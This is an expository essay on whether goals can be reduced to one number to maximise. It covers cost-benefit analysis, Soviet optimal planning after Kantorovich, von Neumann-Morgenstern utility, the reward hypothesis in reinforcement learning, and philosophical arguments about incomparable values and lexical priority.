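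Cost–benefit analysis applies this idea by estimating what people would pay for a benefit, or accept to put up with a harm, and adding up the results. It can include things that have no price, such as safety. If workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of death, then 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million for one expected death. Analysts can use that figure to compare a safer road with a new school, so the method is the closest thing in everyday use to a common scale across domains.

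A policy that gives a rich person $100 and costs a poor person $60 passes a test that counts every dollar equally, with a net gain of $40. But if a dollar to the poor person counts three times as much, the sum is 100 − 180 = −80, and the policy fails. It fails at any weight above about 1.67. A weight of three would follow if the value of an extra dollar were inversely proportional to income and the poor person earned a third as much, but someone still has to decide whether to use weights.

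Kaldor's best defence of the test was that economists can establish whether a policy increases the total and leave politicians to decide whether to compensate the losers. If a government adopts many such policies, most people may gain from enough of them to come out ahead. That argument is persuasive when the losers change from one policy to the next, but much less so when the same poor districts lose each time. Compensation also has costs. If collecting and paying the poor person's $60 used up more than $40 in administration and lost work, the winner could not compensate the loser and still gain, even though the policy passes the test.

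The money test would not protect Ben either. With loaves at $1 and coats at $2.50, a move from the present economy to one where Ana has 100 loaves gains her $70 and loses Ben $50, so it passes by $20. The alternative of 50 loaves for Ana and 20 coats for Ben is also worth $100 in total, so the sum gives no reason to prefer it. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that a policy and its reversal can both pass Kaldor's test, because the policy changes who has what and therefore how people value the goods.

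In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) propose a newer measure that doesn't use money. They start from six requirements, including that the measure should treat people alike, improve when someone gains and nobody loses, and give the best available outcome a score of zero. They prove that only one measure meets all six, apart from the choice of unit. It scales each person's utility so that their best and worst Pareto optimal outcomes are one unit apart, then calculates how far the average utility falls below the highest possible average.

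Suppose Ana's and Ben's utilities rise with the square root of what they get, so that receiving all 100 hours' worth gives either of them a utility of 1 and receiving half gives 0.71. An equal split gives the highest total utility, 1.41. Giving Ana everything gives a total of 1, a loss of 0.21 per person. The present economy gives a total of about 1.25, a loss of only 0.08 per person. On this measure, the wasteful present economy is therefore better than the waste-free one in which Ben has nothing. This result depends on comparing different people's welfare, because the measure treats the distance from worst to best as equal for everyone, however much each person has at stake.

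### Kantorovich's plywood and shadow prices

The largest attempt to optimise a whole country grew out of a 1937 problem in plywood production. The Soviet Plywood Trust asked Leonid Kantorovich, a mathematician in Leningrad, how to divide five kinds of wood among eight peeling machines to produce as much peeled wood as possible in fixed proportions. His method became one of the foundations of linear programming, the study of how to maximise a weighted sum when every limit also applies to a weighted sum.

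Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, explains the idea with two machines and two types of wood, which the factory wants in equal amounts. In a day, the old machine can peel 10 units of either type, while the new one can peel 20 units of type 1 or 40 of type 2. In the best plan, the old machine peels only type 1. The new machine spends half the day on each type, producing 10 units of type 1 and 20 of type 2, so the factory gets 20 units of each.

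This plan implies a set of prices. If a unit of type 1 is worth 2 and a unit of type 2 is worth 1, the old machine earns 20 from type 1 and 10 from type 2, while the new machine earns 40 from either type. A manager who maximised the value of each machine's output could therefore follow the best plan. If both types had the same price, the manager would put the new machine entirely on type 2, and the factory could match at most 10 units of each type.

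Economists call these values shadow prices. Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the 1975 Nobel Prize in economics with Kantorovich, explained in his prize lecture that every resource, intermediate good and final product has one. A resource's shadow price is the rate at which the best achievable result improves when a little more of it becomes available. An extra day on the old machine would allow about 6.7 more matched pairs of wood, and an extra day on the new one about 13.3, so the factory should pay up to twice as much to rent another new machine as another old one.

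Kantorovich realised that the same argument could apply to a country. *Leonid Vitaliyevich Kantorovich*, a page on the Nobel Prize website, notes that planners who knew the right shadow prices could let each factory make its own decisions. He also found prices for land, water and forests, which Soviet planners had treated as free, and a price for time that worked like an interest rate. This was risky because official Soviet doctrine held that only labour creates value. He first called his prices "resolving multipliers" and later "objectively determined valuations", partly so that nobody would mistake them for the subjective values of Western economics.

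Gardner retells a story that shows why Kantorovich wanted to optimise the whole economy. A railway carriage factory in Leningrad used his method to cut sheet metal and halved its scrap. Nearby steel plants relied on that scrap, and party officials summoned Kantorovich on suspicion of sabotage. The military, which needed him for its atomic programme, rescued him. The factory's plan had left out the scrap's value to the steel plants, which a national plan would have included by giving scrap a shadow price too.

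### The System for Optimal Functioning of the Economy

Kantorovich finished a book on national planning in 1942 but could not publish it until 1959. By then Stalin was dead, economic problems were mounting, and Soviet leaders had grown interested in computers. In 1963 the Academy of Sciences set up the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, whose researchers developed what they called the System for Optimal Functioning of the Economy (SOFE). According to the economist Richard Ericson's slides *The Growth and Marcescence of SOFE* (2018), the researchers wanted a nationwide computer network that would gather information, calculate optimal plans and use shadow prices to guide enterprises.

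They also needed something to maximise. For a factory, Kantorovich had taken the desired mix of products as given and maximised how much of that mix was produced. In the two-machine example, the objective function is the smaller of the quantities of type 1 and type 2. For a country, Kantorovich and others proposed maximising production in the proportions that politicians set. Vasily Nemchinov proposed basing the objective on "scientifically based" norms of what people ought to consume. Viktor Volkonskii preferred to use what customers actually demanded.

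Viktor Novozhilov wanted to minimise the total labour that went into a fixed list of final goods, which had the political advantage of expressing prices in labour. In *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union*, Aron Katsenelinboigen (1986) objected that this approach required planners to convert every kind of skilled work into simple labour, and that it took the quantities of final goods as given when an optimal plan should determine them. Katsenelinboigen, who had worked on the system for many years, reports that models based on the usefulness of goods to society became more common. These required someone to put the usefulness of all goods on one scale.

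These objectives could lead to very different plans. If people wanted more meat than the official norms recommended, Volkonskii's planners would raise more cattle and Nemchinov's would not. Novozhilov's planners would produce the amount on their list with as little labour as possible. Each plan could be optimal by its own standard, and planners could not use the mathematics to decide which standard to adopt.

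The planners also lacked reliable data. To know how much steel or cloth each product needed, they relied on more than 400 million norms, which Ericson describes as too numerous for anyone to take seriously. Officials often set the norms too optimistically in order to put pressure on factories, and they changed them arbitrarily. The official balances of many critical goods covered only about 60% of the total, since production was spread across many ministries. The true requirements kept changing with local conditions that nobody in Moscow could know. Researchers could simplify the planning problem enough for their computers to handle, but the result, in Ericson's words, was "precise, optimal solutions to an incorrect/irrelevant problem".

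Soviet organisations installed almost 4,000 automated management systems between 1966 and 1978. Researchers also tried out particular ideas, such as choosing sites for the cement industry in Central Asia. For the long-range plan for 1976–90, Gosplan, the state planning committee, built a model with 18 sectors and a table of flows between 260 products, but it never incorporated the results into an actual plan.

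Gosplan's stated objection was that the optimal plans were at best forecasts, while a Soviet plan was an order. Administrators also saw that enterprises guided by prices would need fewer instructions from them. Katsenelinboigen adds that political leaders had liked mathematical planning because it promised to improve the economy without threatening their power, and lost interest when growth continued to slow. Ericson (2019) concludes that the programme could not have produced workable reforms, because the task was too hard and the political opposition too strong.

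### Which failures better computers would remove

Gosplan never carried out an optimal plan, so we can't learn from the Soviet case how well one would have worked, but we can learn what had to be in place first. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, separates the problems of choosing an objective, collecting data, computing a plan and dealing with politics.

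Better computers help planners most with computation. Shalizi wrote that in 2012 a good program could solve a linear problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop machine. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, but a plan must treat the same product in different places as different goods, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With 1,000 locations, there are 12 billion variables.

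The best general methods he cites could need time that grows roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5, so a problem 1,000 times larger could take about 30 billion times as long. Even if the smaller problem took only a second, the larger one could take about a thousand years. Calculating only the shadow prices and leaving enterprises to choose their own quantities would be no easier.

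These figures are based on the computers and methods of 2012, and a machine 1,000 times faster would cut the thousand years to one. Shalizi's formula also gives an upper limit for any linear problem of that size, so a particular economy might be easier. But economies aren't fully linear. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel even if it carries one passenger, and no known method solves all problems with such fixed costs quickly. Planners could still accept a good plan instead of the best one.

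Better computers would remove only part of the data problem. Sensors and electronic records could replace many of the 400 million norms with measurements, but they would not give factory managers a reason to be truthful. A manager who admits to spare capacity can expect a harder target next year, and Katsenelinboigen points out that the theory of optimal planning assumed managers would report accurately. Alexander Lerner's group in Moscow tried to design rewards for honest reporting, but the work faltered after Lerner lost his post for asking to emigrate to Israel. Even accurate measurements could become unreliable once managers worked to improve their scores, an example of Goodhart's law.

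Political opposition would not disappear either, because officials did not reject the plans for being slow to calculate. A faster computer might even increase opposition by threatening more officials' jobs. But a leader who controlled both the computer and its objective could use them to overrule everyone else. Whether the plan was good for the country would then depend on what the leader chose to maximise.

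Computers help least with choosing the objective. Shalizi points out that Kantorovich's fixed mix of products spares planners from setting the relative value of towels and nappies, but still leaves them to decide how many nappies to make for every towel. No one has real preferences about 12 million products. Voters could choose between summaries of different plans, but planners would still have to fill in the details, and each detail involves further choices about what people should have.

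Markets don't need a central list of values, because people express their wants by buying things. But richer people can outbid poorer ones, as the dowager did for milk, and Shalizi argues that accepting this is also a choice of values. He thinks markets would work better if people had roughly similar amounts to spend, but a society would have to choose that distribution outside the market.

Computers could still make the choice better informed. A council could ask an AI to rank possible budgets under each of a thousand sets of weights for its hospitals, schools and courts. Some budgets might rank low under every set, and the council could discard those without settling any argument about values. It would still have to choose among the rest itself.

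## The view that every coherent goal is the maximisation of one number

Many decision theorists would say the council may already have something to maximise. If its preferences among budgets meet four conditions, it chooses exactly as it would by maximising the average of some score, even if nobody has written that score down. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this holds for any agent. Their theorem doesn't depend on prices or resources, so it applies to a court as well as to a plywood factory.

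### The four conditions

The conditions concern preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 60% chance of short hospital queues and a 40% chance of long ones. If L and N are lotteries, then pL + (1 − p)N is the lottery that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise. The symbol ≿ means "at least as good as" and ~ means "equally good". For all lotteries L, M and N, the agent's preferences must have these properties:

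- Completeness: L ≿ M or M ≿ L, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N. The agent's preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if L ≿ M ≿ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ~ M for some probability p. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N, for any p above 0. Mixing both options with the same third one doesn't change which is better.

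An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u for which

L ≿ M exactly when (expected value of u under L) ≥ (expected value of u under M)

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the proof for a finite set of outcomes in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The mathematics is therefore not in doubt, and critics have to dispute the conditions. Philosophers who think some values cannot be measured on a common scale reject the completeness or continuity condition.

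Independence is the least obvious condition. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a choice between two equally weighted coins. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana. Both coins get you chocolate on tails, but on heads the first gets you an apple and the second a banana. You should prefer the first coin, because the only difference is which fruit you get on heads.

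Yet people often break this rule, most famously in a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would rather have £1 million for certain than an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. But the only difference between the two choices is that the second replaces an 89% chance of £1 million with an 89% chance of nothing in both options, so independence rules out this combination of preferences.

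Bowling and colleagues reply that people's behaviour is a separate matter from their goals. This is a good reply when people have made a mistake, but weaker when they understand the argument and still want the guaranteed million, as some do.

### Building the scale by hand

Suppose the council is considering four outcomes. In A, the best, queues are short in both the hospitals and the courts. In B, they are short only in the hospitals, and in C, only in the courts. In D, the worst, they are long in both. The endpoints of the utility scale are arbitrary, so let A have a utility of 1 and D a utility of 0.

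We then ask the council what chance of A, with D as the alternative, would be as good as having B for certain, and we ask the same about C. If it answers 70% for B and 40% for C, their utilities are 0.7 and 0.4. Continuity guarantees that such break-even points exist.

Suppose a budget has an equal chance of leading to B or C. Independence lets us swap each outcome for a gamble that the council considers equally good. B becomes a 70% chance of A and C becomes a 40% chance of A, so the budget is as good as a 55% chance of A, which is also the average of 0.7 and 0.4. The council should therefore prefer a budget with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of D.

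The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. We can multiply every utility by the same positive number and add any constant without changing any choice. Utility is therefore measured on an interval scale, and "twice the utility" has no meaning. For example, subtracting 0.1 from each of the council's utilities would make B look twice as good as C.

Ratios of differences do have meaning. On the original scale, the gap between A and B is 0.3, and so is the gap between B and C. The two gaps remain equal however we rescale, and their equality means that the council is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C.

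Even these gaps do not measure an amount of benefit, because they also reflect the council's attitude to risk. A more cautious council might need a 90% chance of A before it would give up B. Its utility for B would then be 0.9, although the queues in B are no shorter.

### From whole outcomes to rewards

An AI running a hospital makes decisions all day, and few people could rank every history those decisions could produce. Researchers in reinforcement learning instead score each step with a number called a reward. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), an early attempt to define machine intelligence, adopted a reward signal as the most flexible way to include goals. The agent always seeks reward, but people can make it pursue almost anything by changing what earns reward.

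Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed with Michael Littman in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives (recounted in Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*). Researchers call this the reward hypothesis.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup went further and argued that maximising reward could explain intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skills. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues quote their claim that one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. For example, a kitchen robot's reward might depend on how healthily its user eats.

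Silver and Sutton later suggested that a neural network could work out the reward from the agent's interactions with its user and environment (quoted in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*). The network could combine different signals for different users, but its output would still be one number.

### What a single reward requires

Others were less sure. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis as one of the field's dogmas. Bowling and colleagues had tried to settle the question with a theorem. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and worked out exactly which preferences a reward can express.

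If the preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, every history has a utility, and we can define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings. But that change may depend on the whole history, which a real machine may be unable to store. Most learning methods need a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

This requires a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a step, and let t·A be that step followed by the future A. Each step has a discount γ between 0 and 1. For any two futures A and B, the agent must satisfy

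[1/(1 + γ)] (t·A) + [γ/(1 + γ)] B ~ [1/(1 + γ)] (t·B) + [γ/(1 + γ)] A

When γ is 1, both sides are fair coin tosses. Suppose t is a month of building work at a hospital, A is a good year and B is a bad one. The first toss gives either building work followed by a good year, or a bad year without building work. The second gives either building work followed by a bad year, or a good year without building work. Both tosses offer the same chances of building work and of a good year, so the agent must be indifferent between them. A manager who would hate to delay a good year but would not mind delaying a bad one breaks the condition.

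For other values of γ, putting the step first shrinks the difference between the two futures by that factor. If B is an empty history with a utility of 0, and r(t) is the utility of the step alone, the condition becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γu(A)

So if a step is worth 5, the future after it is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the whole history is worth 14. Applying the same rule to each later step makes the utility of any history a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences can be represented by a Markov reward of this kind if and only if they meet all five conditions. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that this result settles the hypothesis as stated, but argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a different sense.

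A very simple goal can break the fifth condition. Suppose a robot has to paint one door red and another blue, in either order. After a red door it should prefer blue, and after a blue door it should prefer red. But under the rule above, an earlier step can never reverse the preference between two futures, so a reward that depends only on the latest brushstroke cannot express this goal. The reward can express it if it also depends on the first door's colour. In many apparent counterexamples, as in this one, a single number can represent the goal if the machine keeps track of more information.

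### Additivity

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had reached a similar result in a different way. They first added a condition called memorylessness, which requires that an agent's past never change how it ranks its possible futures. Together with the original four conditions, memorylessness implies that each step has a reward and a positive multiplier on the value of everything that follows.

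To get a plain sum of rewards, without multipliers, they needed a stronger condition, additivity. It concerns gambles that lead with probability p to one history and otherwise to another:

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K if and only if p(τ₂·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₂·M) + (1 − p)K

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of reaching the same situation. Replacing one with the other on both sides must not change the comparison, even when N and K differ. Bowling and colleagues showed that, given the original four conditions, additivity is equivalent to their fifth condition with γ fixed at 1.

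The difference between memorylessness and additivity matters when an early choice affects how much later ones are worth. Suppose treatment X gives a patient a first year worth 3 but halves the value of everything afterwards, while treatment Y gives a first year worth 2 and leaves later value unchanged. In the second year the patient can take a trip worth 10 or one worth 8. Choosing the better option each time gives 3 + 5 = 8, but Y followed by the lesser trip gives 2 + 8 = 10. Memorylessness allows this, but additivity rules it out because it requires that two better parts always make a better whole, so an AI can optimise each part separately.

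Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also describe a stricter condition for goals where only the final result matters. Chess and tennis meet it, but gymnastics does not, because the judges score how the gymnast moves. Courts are closer to gymnastics, since a correct verdict after an unfair trial is worse than the same verdict after a fair one. An AI that maximised only the number of correct verdicts would ignore this difference, but a reward for each step of the trial could account for it.

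### Goals with limits

Governments often set a goal and a limit together, which can conflict with independence. Suppose the council tells its AI to treat as many patients as possible without the hospital losing money on average. Plan A treats 50 patients and breaks even. Plan B treats 100 and loses £1 million, so the AI prefers A. Plan C treats nobody and saves £1 million.

Now suppose the council will toss a coin. On tails it will carry out plan C, and on heads it will carry out A or B, whichever the AI has chosen in advance. Choosing A gives an average of 25 patients and a surplus of £500,000, while choosing B gives an average of 50 patients and breaks even, so the AI now prefers B. But if the coin lands on heads, B loses £1 million with no saving from C to offset it, and the AI would want to switch back to A.

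Bowling and colleagues use an example with this structure to show why no single reward can express such a goal. Putting a price on losses would not reproduce the AI's choices either. If £1 million were worth less than 50 patients, the AI would choose B, and if it were worth more, the AI would choose C. If it were worth exactly 50 patients, all three plans would tie.

*The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that several natural kinds of task, including some with multiple objectives and some that involve avoiding risk, have no Markov reward. This doesn't contradict Bowling and colleagues, who agree that such tasks break at least one of the five conditions. The disagreement is over whether a goal that breaks them can still be sensible. In the council's case, the limit makes sense if savings in one place can make up for losses in another, but less sense if the hospital has to survive each toss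 of the coin on its own.

### The case for stating an exchange rate

Bowling and colleagues also consider a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Reducing these to one number is less crude than it may seem, because a taxi that leaves its garage already takes some risk to get somewhere, and the way it drives implies how much risk it takes for each minute saved.

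Suppose that on Monday the taxi takes a motorway that saves 10 minutes but adds a 1 in 10 million risk of a death. On Tuesday it refuses a shortcut that would also save 10 minutes, at a risk of only 1 in 100 million. If it had made the opposite choice on both days, it would have saved the same time at a tenth of the risk. Whatever value we place on a life, the taxi took extra risk without saving any more time.

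A single exchange rate prevents this. If the taxi counts a death as 500 million minutes of delay, the motorway's risk counts as 50 minutes and the shortcut's as 5, so the taxi refuses the motorway and accepts the shortcut. Critics can then object that 500 million minutes, or about 950 years, undervalues a life. If the company didn't state a rate, the taxi's routes would still imply one, or several conflicting ones, but passengers would find it much harder to object.

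*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) uses such an exchange rate for computer security. Its controller can reset a machine that hackers may have broken into. It minimises the time hackers spend in control plus the number of resets multiplied by a weight. At a weight of 2, one reset is as bad as two time steps with hackers in control. An engineer who finds the controller too cautious can change the weight and see what happens.

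Refusing to set any exchange rate between values is itself a drastic policy. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) formalises it with a condition called Safety First, under which any chance of a particular disaster, however small, is worse than any outcome without that chance. A taxi following this rule would take a five-hour detour to reduce the risk of a death by one in a trillion. Few people who refuse to put a price on life travel this way. The argument is strong against anyone who has complete preferences but dislikes expressing them as numbers, though philosophers who deny that all values share a scale reply that a forced choice need not reveal an exchange rate.

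Even so, it may be unwise to give a machine only the final number. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent that has learned only from a total cannot easily adapt when the goal changes. If the council decided to give courts more weight, an AI that had learned about hospitals and courts separately could adjust almost immediately, while one that had learned only from the combined score might have to start again.

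### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem starts from preferences that an agent already has. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern left open what those preferences should be. The council's utility of 0.7 for B came from its own answer. If the council had no answer, or its members gave different ones, the theorem could not supply the number.

The number also doesn't measure anything outside those preferences. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a goal to a sentence, with rewards and utilities as the words and the preferences they represent as the meaning. Different numbers can represent the same preferences, just as different words can express the same meaning, so a utility of 4.3 means nothing by itself.

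Utility is therefore different from efficiency, energy, money or any other quantity that instruments can measure. A council that wanted its courts to be as slow and wasteful as possible could meet all four conditions. So could a council that was indifferent between all outcomes, and its utility function would give every outcome the same number.

The theorem implies that every coherent agent maximises some number, but not that all coherent agents maximise the same one, though the two claims are easy to confuse. A hospital manager and a judge may each have a utility function that covers both hospitals and courts, yet rank the city's budgets in opposite orders.

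### When no option is best

Like the courts' output per pound, expected utility may have no maximum. Imagine a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands on heads. You win 2 units of utility if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected utility is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which grows without limit. An agent who took expected utility at face value would give up any fixed prize, however large, for one game. It also couldn't say that a game with doubled prizes was better, since both sums are infinite. The problem doesn't arise if every lottery has a finite number of outcomes, as Bowling and colleagues assume, or if utility has an upper limit.

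An endless future causes a similar problem, because a reward of 1 a day and a reward of 2 a day both add up to infinity. Bowling and colleagues avoid this by comparing running totals. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some day onwards, its total is never lower, so 2 a day is better than 1 a day.

But for some pairs of policies, neither total stays ahead. Suppose one policy earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, while another earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Their running totals are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 and 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5. The lead alternates forever, so neither policy is better, and they are not equal either. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the value of an endless history as the limit of its totals, and they too note that some policies may not be comparable when no limit exists.

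Sometimes every option can be compared with every other and there is still no best one. Suppose a city has a fund that it can spend only once, and spending it on day n is worth n. Spending it a day later is always worth more, but a city that waits forever gets nothing.

Discounting can solve this. If each day counts for 10% less than the day before, the city does best to spend the fund on day 9 or day 10, which are equally good. A steady reward of 1 a day then adds up to 10 rather than infinity. But the discount is part of the goal, and at this rate a benefit 100 days away counts for about 1/38,000 as much as the same benefit today. Discounting also doesn't always work. If the fund's value doubled each day, it would still always be better to wait another day.

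### When nobody can find the best option

A maximum can also exist without any general way to find it. Suppose an AI must predict whether a computer program will ever stop running, and scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. One of the two answers must be right, so a best choice always exists. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can give the right answer for every program.

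Most practical goals avoid this problem but are still very hard to optimise. Markov rewards are popular largely because they allow a shortcut called dynamic programming. The planner starts with the final step, finds the best action in each possible situation, and uses those results to find the best actions for the step before. With two actions, 1,000 situations and 100 steps, it evaluates about 200,000 combinations of action, situation and step. Trying every sequence of actions would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about a million trillion trillion.

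The shortcut works only if the number of situations is manageable. If we describe a city by 300 yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of 300 hospital beds is free, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible situations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With that many situations, even writing down the goal is difficult. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for turning preferences into rewards, which sorts the possibilities and then looks for break-even points, much as we did with the council. The number of steps it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of combinations of action and observation, but for a city that number is enormous.

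According to Abel and Ho, researchers studying preferences have so far paid little attention to how much computation is needed. An AI in charge of a real city would have to group situations and ignore most of the details. The best plan for this simplified version of the city might serve the people on the hospital's waiting list poorly.

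## The view that some values have no common scale

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only to agents that can compare every pair of options. Some philosophers think people often cannot do this, even when they know all the relevant facts and make no mistakes. If so, some choices have no number to maximise, even with better data.

### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Suppose she thinks hard about both careers and finds neither better than the other. Then the law firm offers her £500 a year more. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra money would make law the better choice, but many people in her position would still not think it was.

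The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the argument in a general form. Applied to the two careers, it has these steps:

- The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
- The better-paid legal career is better than the original legal career.
- The better-paid legal career is not better than the musical one.
- Therefore the original careers were not equally good, because whatever beats one of two equal options must also beat the other.

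Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a woman ranks neither a legal career nor a musical one above the other. She would prefer the legal career with slightly higher pay to the original legal career, but she still wouldn't rank it above music. No utility function can represent these judgements. It would have to give the two original careers the same number, say 10, because she ranks neither above the other. The better-paid legal career would then get a little more, perhaps 10.1, which puts it above music. Raising music to 10.05 would put music above the original legal career, which also contradicts her judgements.

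A large enough improvement would still settle the choice. She might well choose law for an extra £100,000 a year. A council torn between a new library and a new courtroom can try the same test by asking whether an extra £1,000 of books would make it choose the library.

### What might explain the hesitation

When someone can't rank two careers, perhaps one is better and she doesn't know which. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls people who take this view epistemicists. If they are right, a utility function exists and an AI adviser should try to estimate it.

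Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, objects to epistemicism, the view that hard choices are hard because we lack knowledge. Wang uses Jean-Paul Sartre's case of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would still be hard. An epistemicist can answer that the student doesn't know the right weights for these outcomes. This answer is hard to refute, but it is also hard to say what evidence would reveal the weights.

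More thought sometimes removes the difficulty. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, imagine an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. They seem to be in conflict until they work out that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, an agent can expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. Roughly, an option that looks worth 10 may turn out to have one version worth 14 and another worth 6, and the agent can then choose the better one. This is a good reason for an AI to ask questions before it optimises. But Sartre's student could describe both his options in full detail and still be torn between them.

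Another explanation is that "better" is vague, like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the question. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that law is the better career. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that examples like Raz's cannot distinguish this vagueness from incomparability. The philosopher John Broome argues that vagueness rules out incomparability altogether, but critics have found many counterexamples to the principle he relies on.

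If "better" is vague, we can represent her judgements with a set of utility functions, one for each acceptable way of making the word precise. Law is then definitely better only if every function ranks it higher.

Chang's own explanation is that the careers may be "on a par", which she considers a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. She compares Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. Mozart was clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor. We can imagine a series of slightly better sculptors that ends with Michelangelo. Chang thinks that one small step cannot turn a pair we can compare into a pair we cannot, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. If neither was more creative and they were not equal, some other relation must hold between them. (She therefore keeps the word "incomparable" for pairs with no such relation.)

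Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". The argument resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, although removing all of them does.

Parity would also rule out an ordinary utility function, since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang gives a proof that ranges of numbers cannot represent parity either. Suppose law gets a range of 4 to 8 and music 5 to 7, and one career counts as better only if its whole range is higher. The better-paid legal career might get 4.1 to 8.1, which overlaps with 4 to 8, so it would not count as better than the original. A set of utility functions avoids this particular problem, because every function can rank the better-paid legal career above the original while the functions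 differ on where music ranks.

A set of utility functions can reproduce the same hesitation whether it comes from vagueness, parity or incomparability, so someone building an AI may not need to decide between them. Only the epistemicists think there is a single correct function.

### Berlin's pluralism

Isaiah Berlin argued that fundamental values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. Spizzirri (2026) applies this to AI in *The Specification Trap*. If Berlin was right, there are no correct weights for engineers to find. For example, an AI that moderates online posts has to balance free expression against users' safety, and any fixed weights would hide the conflict between them. Written principles don't remove such conflicts either, since an instruction to be both helpful and harmless leaves the AI to decide what to do when it can't be both.

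Raz thought that some relationships depend on refusing a common scale. He imagined someone offering you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. In his view, someone who is prepared to compare companionship with money is not capable of that kind of companionship. He did not think people are indignant because companionship is worth more than the money. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on social conventions. But even if it does, an AI adviser that tried to find the right price would misunderstand its user.

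Different values do not always make options incomparable. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. These options serve very different values, yet nobody finds the choice hard. Similarly, a council could easily choose between keeping its hospitals open and repainting a courtroom. Berlin's view is therefore compatible with an AI that can rank most but not all of a city's possible budgets.

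Spizzirri's conclusion is also limited to values that engineers fix in advance and never revise. Spizzirri accepts that such values are often adequate for an AI with a narrow task and people monitoring it.

### Values that always come first

People can also refuse to set an exchange rate because they think one value always outranks another. For example, a council might hold that any gain in safety, however small, matters more than any gain in speed. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Such a ranking can compare any two options, but Debreu (1954) showed in *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function* that no ordinary utility function can represent it when both goods vary continuously.

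Let safety and speed each take any value from 0 to 1, and suppose that a utility function u(safety, speed) did represent the ranking.

1. At any level of safety s, the fastest option is better than the slowest, so u(s, 1) is greater than u(s, 0). There is a gap between these two numbers.
2. If t is safer than s, even the slowest option at t is better than the fastest at s, so u(t, 0) is greater than u(s, 1). The gaps for different levels of safety therefore never overlap.
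3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of whole numbers. So every level of safety has a fraction that no other level shares.
4. We can arrange all fractions in one endless list, but Georg Cantor proved that no list can include every number between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions for all the levels of safety, so u cannot exist.

Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, found that some finance textbooks wrongly treated completeness and transitivity as enough to guarantee a utility function.

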